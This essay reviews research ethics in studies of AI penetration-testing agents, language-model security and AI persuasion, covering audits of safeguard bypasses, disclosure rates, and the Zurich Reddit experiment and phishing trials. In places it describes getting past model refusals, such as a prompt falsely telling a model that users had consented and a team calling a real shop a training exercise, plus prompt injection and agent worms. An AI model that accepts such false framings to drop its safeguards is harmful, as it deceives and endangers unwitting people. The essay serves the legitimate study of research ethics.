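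A better rule would require review when the agent could reach systems or personal data whose owners had not agreed to the test. It would exclude an attack on a training platform but include one on the robot manufacturers' servers. It would also cover an offline experiment on real customers' records, which a rule about internet access could miss.

### Nine bypasses or twelve

Happe and Cito report a bypass rate of about 23 per cent in the Scopus papers and 21 per cent in those from the citation search. These rates correspond to 8 of 35 papers and 4 of 19, or 12 in total. In three of the 12, researchers chose a model with weaker safeguards instead of defeating those of a stricter one. Without those three, nine bypasses remain, and the rates are 17 per cent (6 of 35) and 16 per cent (3 of 19).

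The combined figure is more useful to defenders. Happe and Cito warn against assuming that an attacker's model will refuse harmful requests, and how the attacker avoided the refusal makes no difference to the victim. But the distinction is essential for disclosure, because a team that gets past a commercial model's refusals has a finding to report to the company that runs it, while a team that downloads a model with its safeguards already removed has learned nothing that the original developer could fix. The three papers therefore belong in a count of how researchers avoid refusals, but not in the denominator for unreported bypasses.

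Some of the nine may have had little to report as well. *PentestGPT* cites earlier publications for the jailbreak techniques it used, so the developers could already have read about them. The audit does not separate new bypasses from copied ones, and if only two or three of the nine used new ones, the count of zero would be less significant than it appears.

Such a count can easily shift, as the earlier draft shows. It also had nine papers that defeated or avoided safeguards, but none were from 2023. The current nine include *Getting pwn'd by AI*, which appeared that year, so at least one paper changed category even though the total stayed the same.

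### Comparison with the 2025 version

The audit grew out of a smaller 2025 study by Happe and Cito. In a revision titled *Ethics Statements in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Agent Research* (Happe and Cito, 2025), they found that 13 of 15 prototypes, or 87 per cent, mentioned ethical considerations. One, again *AutoAttacker*, mentioned an ethics board. Ten of the 15 released their source code or other materials.

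The 2025 figure of 87 per cent and the 2026 figure of 37 per cent do not show that ethics declined within a year, because they measure different things in different sets of papers. The 2025 study counted any mention of ethics or potential abuse, including a dedicated paragraph or a passage on limitations, whereas the 37 per cent covers only titled ethics sections. Its table has 16 entries, although the text gives the number of prototypes as 15, and only nine of the entries are in the 2026 audit. The 2025 study consisted mostly of well-known prototypes and benchmarks, while the 2026 audit includes many papers from minor conferences, where authors may have had less guidance about ethics.

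The coding also differed. In 2025, Happe and Cito each read all the papers, developed themes separately and then settled their disagreements. This method involved more human judgement per paper than the 2026 procedure, but it did not score flaws and bypasses separately. It also had no "not applicable" category for safeguards, so readers could not tell whether a disclosure was missing or unnecessary.

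The older version is still useful as a record of the reasons authors gave. For nine of the 15 prototypes, they argued that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. For three, they described the agent as too weak for real attacks. Others pointed out that similar tools were already public, that criminals were already using language models, or that openness would help people who make decisions about AI. Most of these arguments are reasons to publish and do not address how to prevent misuse, which helps explain how a paper can discuss ethics at length and still score zero for countermeasures.

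The claim that an agent is weak can also conflict with the results in the same paper. Happe and Cito cite Incalmo, a system by Singer and colleagues that helps language models attack networks in several stages. Singer and colleagues report full success in 5 of 10 simulated networks and at least partial success in 9, but they say in the ethics section that Incalmo has only five exploits, which limits the harm it could do. Both statements may be true, but readers need to know why having five exploits limits the harm if they were enough for full success in half of the networks.

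### What the counts can and cannot support

Happe and Cito scored what the papers reported, and they present a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as an accusation. A team may have had ethics approval and not mentioned it. Space is one likely reason, since at least four of the papers are only three or four pages long. Scoring texts can also rate a paper too highly. The impact statement in the Illinois team's first paper omits the tests on real websites, so an auditor who read only that statement would have given the paper full marks for using a protected environment.

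Two people checking whether a paper has a titled ethics section or public code will nearly always agree. They may disagree about whether a sentence on "responsible use" recognises dual use, or whether a promise to work with the security community is a concrete countermeasure, so those scores are less reliable. *PentestGPT* makes such a promise, and the audit gives it no credit for a countermeasure. That seems right because the promise includes no specific action, but another coder could have scored it as partial.

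Having one main coder makes such judgements consistent, though any mistake in the rules affects all 54 papers. Language models can catch an overlooked passage, but they are less help with a doubtful definition because they apply the one they are given. A second person coding the papers without seeing the first scores would be a stronger check, particularly on which safeguards apply. Removing one paper from the nine bypasses would have little effect, but if the second coder decided that one more team had found a new flaw and not disclosed it, the disclosure rate would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

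The audit also cannot show whether the new conference rules work. Happe and Cito call the results a "pre-regulation baseline", since 35 of the 54 papers appeared before 2026. The label needs qualification, because Hantke and colleagues show that USENIX Security had already made ethics sections compulsory for 2025. More importantly, the rules of the four leading security conferences did not apply to most of these papers, whatever their date. Of the 35 papers in Scopus, only *PentestGPT* appeared at one of the four, at USENIX Security in 2024, a year before the change. Most of the other 34 appeared in journals or at smaller meetings, and the 19 papers outside Scopus were preprints.

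Most of the papers fail the requirements of USENIX Security or IEEE S&P, but this is not very informative because few were submitted to either conference. The finding does show that a strict policy at a leading conference will not affect much of the research on offensive agents unless smaller conferences adopt it and preprint authors follow it voluntarily.

Practice has not steadily improved without such rules. By the earlier draft's strict count, 5 of 9 papers from 2024 explicitly recognised dual use, compared with 6 of 25 in 2025 and 9 of 19 in 2026. One paper from 2024, one from 2025 and two from 2026 included explicit countermeasures. The numbers are too small to show a trend in either direction, but nothing in them suggests that researchers were beginning to solve the problem by themselves.

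Happe and Cito predict that compulsory ethics sections will not close the gap. A conference can easily check for a heading, so authors will supply one, and a paper could then meet every formal requirement while its authors release an unrestricted agent. Happe and Cito see a partial exception in USENIX Security's 2026 rules, which ask authors to state the harms they have not mitigated. The audit's figures give the prediction some support. Of the 54 papers, 20 have a titled ethics section and only 8 have a countermeasure, so at least 12 have the section but no countermeasure. But most of those authors wrote voluntarily and without detailed instructions, so papers written under the USENIX rules would be a much better test.

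### The checklist

To move authors from discussing misuse towards preventing it, Happe and Cito propose a checklist for papers on offensive agents:

1. Include a titled ethics section, and describe the benefit of the work in a way that readers can weigh against the harm.
2. Analyse the possible negative effects and recognise dual use.
3. Consider how the agent's abilities may grow as models improve.
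4. Describe how the experiment was contained. Where they apply, report ethics board review and coordinated disclosure.
5. List the concrete measures taken to prevent misuse, and state which harms remain.

They consider the last item crucial. They also argue that the checklist is realistic, because the teams behind some of the 54 papers already restrict access to their agent, withhold prompts or notify a model's developer before publishing.

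The team that attacked the furniture retailer's website could complete much of the list in a page. It would explain that the agent may help small shops find flaws cheaply, and that thieves could use it against the same shops. It would give the dates when the retailer granted permission and when the team reported the flaw and the bypass. For the third item, it could test the finished agent with the strongest model available.

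The fifth item would be harder to satisfy. If the team offers its code only to approved researchers, somebody has to check each request, possibly for years after the students who wrote the agent have left. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce the results, as happened with the Illinois papers. The team might reasonably decide to publish the code once the shop program has a fix and the developer has had time to close the bypass. It would then have to admit that criminals could point the same agent at other software, and explain why the benefit to defenders justifies that risk. This answer would satisfy the checklist because it names the remaining harm and gives reviewers a decision they can challenge.

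## How often other security papers report review and disclosure

The low counts for papers on offensive agents are hard to judge without comparable figures for other security research. Several teams have counted how often papers in security and neighbouring fields discuss ethics, report board review or mention disclosure. Their figures for disclosure range from zero to 70 per cent. Some of that variation reflects real differences in practice, but much of it comes from which papers each team included in the total.

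### The four leading conferences in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS published in 2024, the last year before any of the four made an ethics section compulsory. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, or 73 per cent. Of the rest, 270 had a separate section with a heading such as "Ethics", and 45 discussed the subject elsewhere. More than half of the papers had only one coder, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of the whole set.

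Most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and reported neither a specific vulnerability nor research on people, so not all 839 are cases of neglect. The 45 papers without a separate section varied widely. In one, the authors explained that they had not named the brands of vulnerable devices because of ethical concerns. A few authors wrote only that they had followed ethical guidelines, without saying which.

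The keyword search by Hantke and colleagues gives a rough check on the manual count:

| Conference | Papers | Any ethics discussion | Mention of disclosure | Ethics-related words (Hantke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 118 (28%) | 28.3% |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 54 (20%) | 23.0% |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 33 (24%) | 20.7% |
| CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 52 (16%) | 16.5% |
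| All four | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 257 (22%) | 22.3% |

Both methods rank USENIX Security first and IEEE S&P second, and they give almost the same result for NDSS. At NDSS, more papers mention disclosure than discuss ethics, so at least four must mention disclosure without including anything the coders recognised as ethical discussion. A count of ethics sections therefore misses some disclosures.

Disclosure is mentioned in 257 papers, or 22 per cent of the total. As in the audit of offensive agents, the share among papers that report a new flaw would be more informative. The coders had a label for papers that discuss a vulnerability but include no disclosure, but the published tables don't give the number of these papers.

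Among the papers that discussed ethics, the most common topic was the balance of risks and benefits (159 papers), followed by confidentiality (110) and informed consent (89). Only 36 papers named *The Menlo Report*. Sri Ramulu and colleagues still conclude that researchers write too little about balancing harms and benefits, since 159 papers are only 14 per cent of the year's output and the discussions were often brief.

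### An earlier baseline

In *Ethics of Computer Security and Privacy Research*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched 3,756 papers from CCS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security for 2010 to 2022 for terms such as "ethic", "IRB" and "responsible disclosure". The search returned 963 papers. After reading the relevant passages, they confirmed that 819, or 22 per cent of the full set, discussed ethical issues and what the researchers had done about them. Of those 819 papers, 331 mentioned an IRB or similar body and 206 mentioned responsible disclosure.

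The share of papers that addressed ethics was three to four times higher in the last two years studied than in the first two. This share tended to jump when a conference first mentioned ethics in its call for papers, then slip back. Li and colleagues suggest that authors first added statements to satisfy the new rule and later dropped the ones that seemed unnecessary.

Whether a paper addressed ethics depended more on its subject than on the conference. About 80 per cent of papers on usable security and user studies did so, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in cryptography, software security and machine learning. Research on offensive agents falls partly within software security and machine learning, where authors have had few examples to follow.

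### What the board figures show

Authors who study people write about ethics far more often. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 102 of the 116 human-subjects papers from 2024 discussed ethics, and 90 had a separate section on it. Informed consent appeared in 64 papers and confidentiality in 72.

It is harder to establish how many of the 116 had a board's approval. In a paragraph about these papers, Sri Ramulu and colleagues write that "all but 17" mentioned approval. In the appendix, however, 17 is the number of papers, out of all 1,154, that fall under "no review board present", so it can't be subtracted from 116 to give 99 papers, or 85 per cent, with approval.

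The figure of 99 is also inconsistent with the appendix. The text counts another 52 papers that mentioned board approval but did not involve human subjects, which would make 151 in total, yet the appendix lists only 121 approvals and 19 exemptions, or 140. Subtracting the 52 leaves 69 human-subjects papers with approval, or 88 if exemptions count, so the true share is probably between 59 and 76 per cent. Some of the remaining authors wanted a review but had no board to ask, a problem mentioned in nine papers.

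Research on offensive agents seldom studies people directly, so the better comparison is with the 1,038 papers without human subjects. Of these, 52 (5 per cent) mention a review board. At that rate, a set of 54 papers would contain two or three that mention one, and about a quarter of such sets would contain one or none. The single ethics screening that Happe and Cito found is therefore close to normal for technical security research.

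### How researchers and reviewers decide

Researchers may also report little of their ethical reasoning in a paper. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security and privacy researchers, including doctoral students, professors and people in industry. Some had chaired conferences or served on ethics committees. Most described ethics as weighing harm against benefit, and several counted harm to companies, running systems and the environment as well as to people. They had no common standard for weighing harm and benefit. Most had received no formal training and relied on instinct, experience or what an adviser had taught them.

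Researchers who ran user studies or tested live systems tended to consider ethics while designing the experiment, whereas some with more technical projects considered it only when writing up. Several had abandoned ideas because they could find no acceptable method. One wanted to reproduce sophisticated attacks but could not see how to do so on a university network. The published record omits abandoned studies, so it understates how often ethical doubts change what researchers do.

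The interviewees often contacted a review board because they had to, and few said that it made them think deeply. One said that three-month waits were a common problem. Another had seen authors give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Some considered disclosure routine, but others had struggled to find out which software library contained a flaw or who maintained it. In *Ethics in Security Research* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had already noted a lack of legal help and of guidance for particular kinds of security research.

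Reviewers can judge a study's ethics only from the authors' account. One reviewer doubted that they could tell whether research had been ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." Another had rejected papers whose authors did not explain the details well enough. Reviewers also apply different standards. One interviewee complained about colleagues who object to an attack on an American company's firewall, accept a breach of China's national firewall, and still insist that the rules are clear-cut. In another case, a reviewer objected to a study after wrongly assuming that students at the authors' university shared rooms.

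The interviewees disagreed about how to handle finished work that was unethical. One wanted to reject it immediately, another would publish nearly everything as a lesson, and a third thought rejection was pointless because the harm had already happened. All 24 had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most. Even so, their accounts suggest that how many papers include an ethics section depends partly on what authors expect reviewers to ask for.

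### Language-model security and the count of zero

Lent and colleagues studied a field closer to AI agents. They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language models and defences against those attacks. All came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for natural language processing research. Forty-one of the papers did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

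The other 39 papers, or 49 per cent, did discuss ethics, a much higher share than at the security conferences, but none reported contacting anyone about a flaw. Lent and colleagues are unlikely to have missed a clear statement, because they read the sections where one would normally appear, including the footnotes, and then searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

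The choice of models partly explains why none of these papers reported disclosure. Some researchers attacked small models that they had trained themselves. If a team builds a text classifier and then fools it with altered spelling, no outside company owns the model, so there is nobody to notify. The same often applies to studies of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. When a researcher poisons a private copy of a model to demonstrate a backdoor, the public version is unaffected.

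Many other papers attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which were several years old by the end of the survey. Lent and colleagues still consider these models candidates for disclosure because Google and Meta offer official versions that people continue to use. The case for disclosure is weaker than for ordinary software because neither company can repair copies that others have downloaded, and retraining an old model may cost more than it is worth. A report could at least lead to a warning on the download page.

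Lent and colleagues note that even researchers who worked with models from companies such as OpenAI did not state whether they had reported their findings. The models' age and ownership do not explain this omission in papers on newer commercial models. A missing report matters most in these papers, but the survey does not give their number. Its label for GPT models combines GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can change, with GPT-2 and others that anyone can download.

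None of the 80 papers reported disclosure, but it is unknown how many had findings that called for it. If all 80 did, the true disclosure rate would probably be below 5 per cent, but if only ten did, it could be as high as 31 per cent. Some of the papers mainly proposed defences, which reduces the number of applicable cases.

The search terms also favoured older models. Lent and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs, backdoors and the recovery of private data, but not for jailbreaks or prompt injection, which researchers often try on commercial systems. They also excluded preprints, although in Happe and Cito's audit every paper that reported ethics review, disclosure or restricted access was a preprint. Outside their sample, they found a good example in work by Carlini and colleagues, who reported an attack to OpenAI and published after the company responded and reduced the risk.

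Research on language models in general shows no steady progress either. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) assessed more than 2,000 works from 2020 to mid-2024. Among the papers that claimed to beat all earlier results, a third addressed ethics, and the share fell between 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with manual checks about 92 per cent of the time on average, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

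### Privacy and security papers compared

The counts so far mostly include papers that had nothing to disclose. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, avoided much of this problem in 2026 by choosing papers whose authors had actively looked for security flaws or privacy violations. They took 23 security papers and 19 privacy papers published between 2018 and 2025:

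| What the authors reported | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Told all the responsible parties | 16 (70%) | 4 (21%) |
| Told some of them | 1 (4%) | 3 (16%) |
| No disclosure | 6 (26%) | 12 (63%) |

The samples are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap this wide would appear in only about two of a thousand comparisons if the two fields had the same underlying rate of full disclosure. The security figure would be even higher without two papers that explained why they reported nothing. In one case, the newest version of the software had already fixed every flaw, and in the other, the blockchain's anonymity made it impossible to find the people responsible.

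The privacy sample is less typical of its field. Koch and colleagues searched for papers whose title or abstract named a European or Californian privacy law and used a word such as "violation". This search favours studies of legal compliance, such as whether websites respect a visitor's refusal of cookies.

Written conference rules explain little of the difference. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most did not specifically require disclosure. None explicitly required authors to disclose privacy problems, though some wording was broad enough to include them. The CCS call did not mention disclosure until 2026, yet 52 CCS papers mentioned it in 2024. Security researchers seem to follow a custom that reviewers enforce whether or not the call for papers mentions it.

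Koch and colleagues argue that the custom makes less sense for privacy research. If a website's cookie notice breaks the law, a criminal usually gains nothing from knowing it, and the same notice may be legal in another country. Secretly collecting political views or location data is more dangerous because someone could steal the data. But a researcher who watches an app send such data cannot easily prove that the company stores it.

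Deciding whom to tell is also more awkward, because the company behind a violation may face a fine. Warning the company may help it avoid a fine, while reporting it to the regulator may lead to one. Privacy researchers have made different choices. One team notified developers directly because it did not want to expose them to financial harm. Another wrote to the 23 companies named in its paper, using a method from earlier research in which letters from a legal academic that mentioned possible fines had led more website owners to fix the problem.

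Koch and colleagues also worry that compulsory disclosure would let companies wait for researchers to find their mistakes. This objection is weaker than their argument about harm because it applies equally to security flaws, where disclosure is long established. They leave open whether privacy research should have its own disclosure rule.

### Prompt injection and agent security

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads and then obeys. In two papers from 2026, authors handled such findings quite differently, but two papers are too few to show how common either approach is.

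*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) concerns attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. Its authors ran every test on their own accounts and told the maintainers of the affected software before posting the paper. They withheld the products' names, the version numbers and the exact text of the attacks, and plan to release more once fixes exist or an agreed date arrives. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, and an auditor could score it easily.

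*ADVERSA* (2026) got past the safeguards of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and notified none of the companies. The paper's stated reason is that the successful prompts relied on familiar tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as academic work, and revealed no new technical flaw. Yet it also withholds the exact prompts because they might help an attacker. Prompts useful enough to withhold would probably also have helped the companies test their safeguards. An audit that recorded only vendor contact would not distinguish this paper, which explains its decision, from one that never mentions disclosure.

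### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Sample | Years | Discusses ethics | Reports disclosure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3,756 papers, three leading security conferences | 2010–2022 | 819 (22%) | 206 (5%) | All papers |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 papers, four leading security conferences | 2024 | 315 (27%) | 257 (22%) | All papers |
| Hantke and colleagues | Papers from the same four conferences | 2024, from a series starting in 2000 | 22.3%, by keyword | Not counted | All papers |
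| Lent and colleagues | 80 papers on language-model security | 2019–2024 | 39 (49%) | 0 | All papers in the sample |
| Koch and colleagues, security | 23 papers | 2018–2025 | Not counted | 16 (70%) in full | Papers that looked for flaws |
| Koch and colleagues, privacy | 19 papers | 2018–2025 | Not counted | 4 (21%) in full | Papers that looked for violations |
| Happe and Cito | 54 papers on offensive agents | 2023–2026 | 20 (37%), titled sections only | 1 | One paper with new flaws |
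| de Wynter | More than 2,000 works on language models | 2020–2024 | A third | Not counted | Papers that claimed record results |

The two counts for 2024 are the easiest to compare because they cover the same conferences. Koch and colleagues' results for the two fields can also be compared, because the same people applied the same rules to both.

Disclosure has probably become more common over time, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Li and colleagues found disclosure in 5 per cent of the papers they examined, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues found it in 22 per cent. The earlier figure is an average over 13 years in which the practice was growing, and Li and colleagues counted disclosures only in papers with a confirmed ethics statement. The later study also included NDSS, but this makes almost no difference, because the 2024 figure is still 22 per cent without it.

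The keyword counts show the risk of combining studies into one trend. Li and colleagues' average for 2010 to 2022 is almost the same as Hantke and colleagues' figure for 2024 alone, although both teams found strong growth. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues searched for "responsible disclosure" as well as words about ethics, while Hantke and colleagues drew their terms from sections with "ethic" in the heading.

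Koch and colleagues' 70 per cent and Sri Ramulu and colleagues' 22 per cent are also consistent. If 70 per cent of security researchers who look for flaws report them, the 257 papers from 2024 would correspond to about 370 papers with something to report, or roughly a third of that year's total. This is plausible for conferences that also publish much theory and system design. The estimate is rough because the 70 per cent comes from a sample of 23, so the true rate could be anywhere between 47 and 87 per cent.

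Disclosure is most common when someone can fix the flaw and a criminal could exploit it before then. The faulty program behind the furniture retailer's website meets both conditions. A misleading cookie notice usually fails the second, and a weakness in a researcher's own small model fails the first. Flaws in commercial language models often meet both, so papers' silence about disclosing them probably has more to do with habit and with the companies themselves. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws.

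When an offensive agent finds a new flaw in software that other people use, its authors are doing the same work as the security researchers in Koch and colleagues' sample. Reviewers can reasonably expect them to follow the same custom.

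## Experiments on people: AI persuasion on Reddit and AI phishing trials

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws that someone can repair. When a language model argues with people or sends them fraudulent emails, there may be no flaw to report, and ethics review is those people's main protection. An experiment on the discussion site Reddit by researchers linked to the University of Zurich is a well-documented test of that protection. It studied persuasion and involved no hacking, but it is relevant to offensive agents because a phishing agent also deceives strangers with text that a model writes for each of them, and because an ethics committee had looked at the plan beforehand. Sri Ramulu and colleagues mention it among studies whose ethically ambiguous methods have attracted attention.

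### Arguments under invented identities

The forum, r/changemyview, has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum's moderators do not allow undisclosed AI text. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted there through accounts whose replies came from language models. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

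1. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions.
2. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, the researchers used a model that they had trained on earlier replies that had won deltas.
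3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the text for harmful content. The account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Many replies included a false life story. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed an archive of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some identity in the first person. A language model labelled the comments, and the two researchers found no systematic errors in a sample of 100.

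The researchers also gave their model false information. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, which told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. If the model would otherwise have refused, the prompt bypassed a safeguard, much like the furniture team's claim that a real shop was a training exercise.

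Counts of the comments differ. The draft, which the researchers wrote during the experiment, gives 1,061 posts that had received a reply. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive. The moderators' figure was about 1,700, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The researchers had started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon under a "shadow ban", which hides an account's posts from everyone else. The draft leaves out these bans and stresses that no user ever suspected AI.

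The researchers analysed 478 discussions. Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent, against about 3 per cent for human users. The comparison with people is weak because human users choose which posts to answer. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts, which had since been deleted, and the draft does not examine whether those discussions had gone differently. Random assignment makes the comparison between the AI conditions stronger, and that comparison suggests that profiling users, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

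### What the ethics committee reviewed

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. The application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. Only the Reddit study used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". According to a university spokesperson in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding.

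The phrase "as much as possible" was open to interpretation, and the researchers maintained that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. The advice to follow the forum's rules was unambiguous. Those rules banned undisclosed AI, which the study depended on, so the committee had in effect advised against the design without rejecting it. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, and gave the moderators an approval number.

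According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but during the experiment the researchers switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without consulting the committee. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that let researchers submit a group of studies to the committee before settling the details of each. Such a provision is only safe if researchers have to return to the committee once they know the details.

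The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were involved by then. If that is right, the lead researcher had already left the university that gave the ethics opinion before the experiment began.

### How the users found out

The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a "disclosure step". The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologise publicly and require moderators' permission for such studies in future. They waited for the university's answer before telling the forum's users on 26 April.

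The university replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It said it had no power to stop publication and saw no good reason to, since the study had produced important insights at minimal risk. Outside researchers disagreed that the risk was minimal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

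Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced on 28 April that the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they apologised for the discomfort they had caused and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

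For most users, the moderators' post was the closest thing to a debriefing. In an ordinary debriefing, researchers explain the deception to each participant, correct any false information and offer help to anyone who was upset by it. To find out about this deception, someone who had confided in a supposed fellow survivor had to come across the post and recognise an account name. The post listed only the 13 accounts that Reddit had not yet removed.

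### Phishing trials with volunteers

Phishing tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link or revealing a password, and spear phishing targets a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested software that automatically gathered public information about participants and wrote the emails. Participants clicked a link in 54 per cent of its messages, the same rate as for messages by human experts. The rate was 56 per cent when the software had some human help and 12 per cent for control emails. These rates may be too low, because some participants may not have checked their email. A click also does not show that someone would have entered a password.

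*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) tested phishing simulations and personalised training with 51 student volunteers. The students consented orally and online, and learned in a debriefing that nobody had broken into their real accounts. The department consulted the university's IRB, which classified the work as low-risk educational research that did not need full review. Some students were recruited through classroom announcements, which might have made it awkward to decline.

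Other recent studies don't send any phishing messages. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), researchers recruited working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. For $5, participants described themselves and their workplaces, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used such details to write spear-phishing messages. Participants read and rated the messages inside the survey, knowing that they were simulated and AI-generated. The researchers had IRB approval and classified the study as minimal risk, but they had no documented process for screening the messages before participants saw them.

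*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings. One group read three AI-written phishing emails and another read three real ones from an industry database, with two harmless messages mixed into each set. Such a study can show whether AI-written messages look suspicious, but not how many people would click on one while busy, because the participants are already judging emails when they see it.

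The design of *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) comes closer to ordinary behaviour, although it tested a way of detecting phishing rather than AI-written messages. Participants agreed to join a study without being told that it involved phishing. They handled email as a fictitious person, in software that blocked the links, and the researchers checked throughout that the addresses led nowhere. Afterwards, the researchers debriefed participants on the study's purpose.

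### Eight weeks of covert persuasion, with consent

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a similar kind of partial disclosure in a study much larger than the Zurich one. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited registered voters to use it. Participants consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

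- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The covert effect was small partly because 40 per cent of the people in the first group never encountered the subject.

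Yale's and Columbia's boards both deemed the study exempt. A system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations so that they could step in. The ethics statement does not describe a debriefing, which is a weakness in a study that gave people a chatbot with a secret aim. By contrast, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone who heard arguments for a conspiracy completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. Participants in that study also knew that they were talking to an AI and that its information might be inaccurate.

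| Study | Consent and deception | Debriefing | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | No consent; hidden AI, false identities and profiling | Public post by the moderators | Non-binding advice, which the researchers described as approval |
| Velez and colleagues | Consent to possible persuasion; hidden instruction to the chatbot | Not mentioned in the ethics statement | Exempt at two universities |
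| *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* | Consent to take part | Yes | Full review unnecessary |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | Consent; participants knew the messages were simulated | Little left to reveal | IRB approval |
| *URL Inspection Tasks* | Consent to a study, without mention of phishing | Yes | IRB approval, minimal risk |

The Zurich researchers and Velez and colleagues also handled changes to their studies differently. Velez and colleagues kept the hidden instruction fixed once the eight weeks began. When too few people encountered the subject, they added an economics news story and topic suggestions for every group, and they list both additions among six departures from their registered plan. The list doesn't show whether the boards reviewed the additions first, but readers can see what changed and judge whether it mattered. Users of r/changemyview learned from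 the moderators' complaint that the Zurich researchers had switched to personalised arguments.

Changes like these are easy to overlook in experiments with language models, because a new sentence in a prompt takes seconds to write and may alter what every participant experiences. A useful ethics plan would therefore list the changes that need fresh approval, such as collecting new personal data, inventing identities or studying a new group of people.

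### Whether only secret tests are realistic

The Zurich researchers defended their secrecy on scientific grounds. Earlier studies often paid people to talk to a chatbot in an artificial setting, and someone who expects manipulation may resist it, whereas criminals and propagandists give no warning. In comments quoted by the Washington Post, the researchers argued that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts". The kernel researchers had given much the same reason for not telling the Linux maintainers about their flawed patches.

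This argument has some merit. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been more cautious because they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the setting was not entirely natural.

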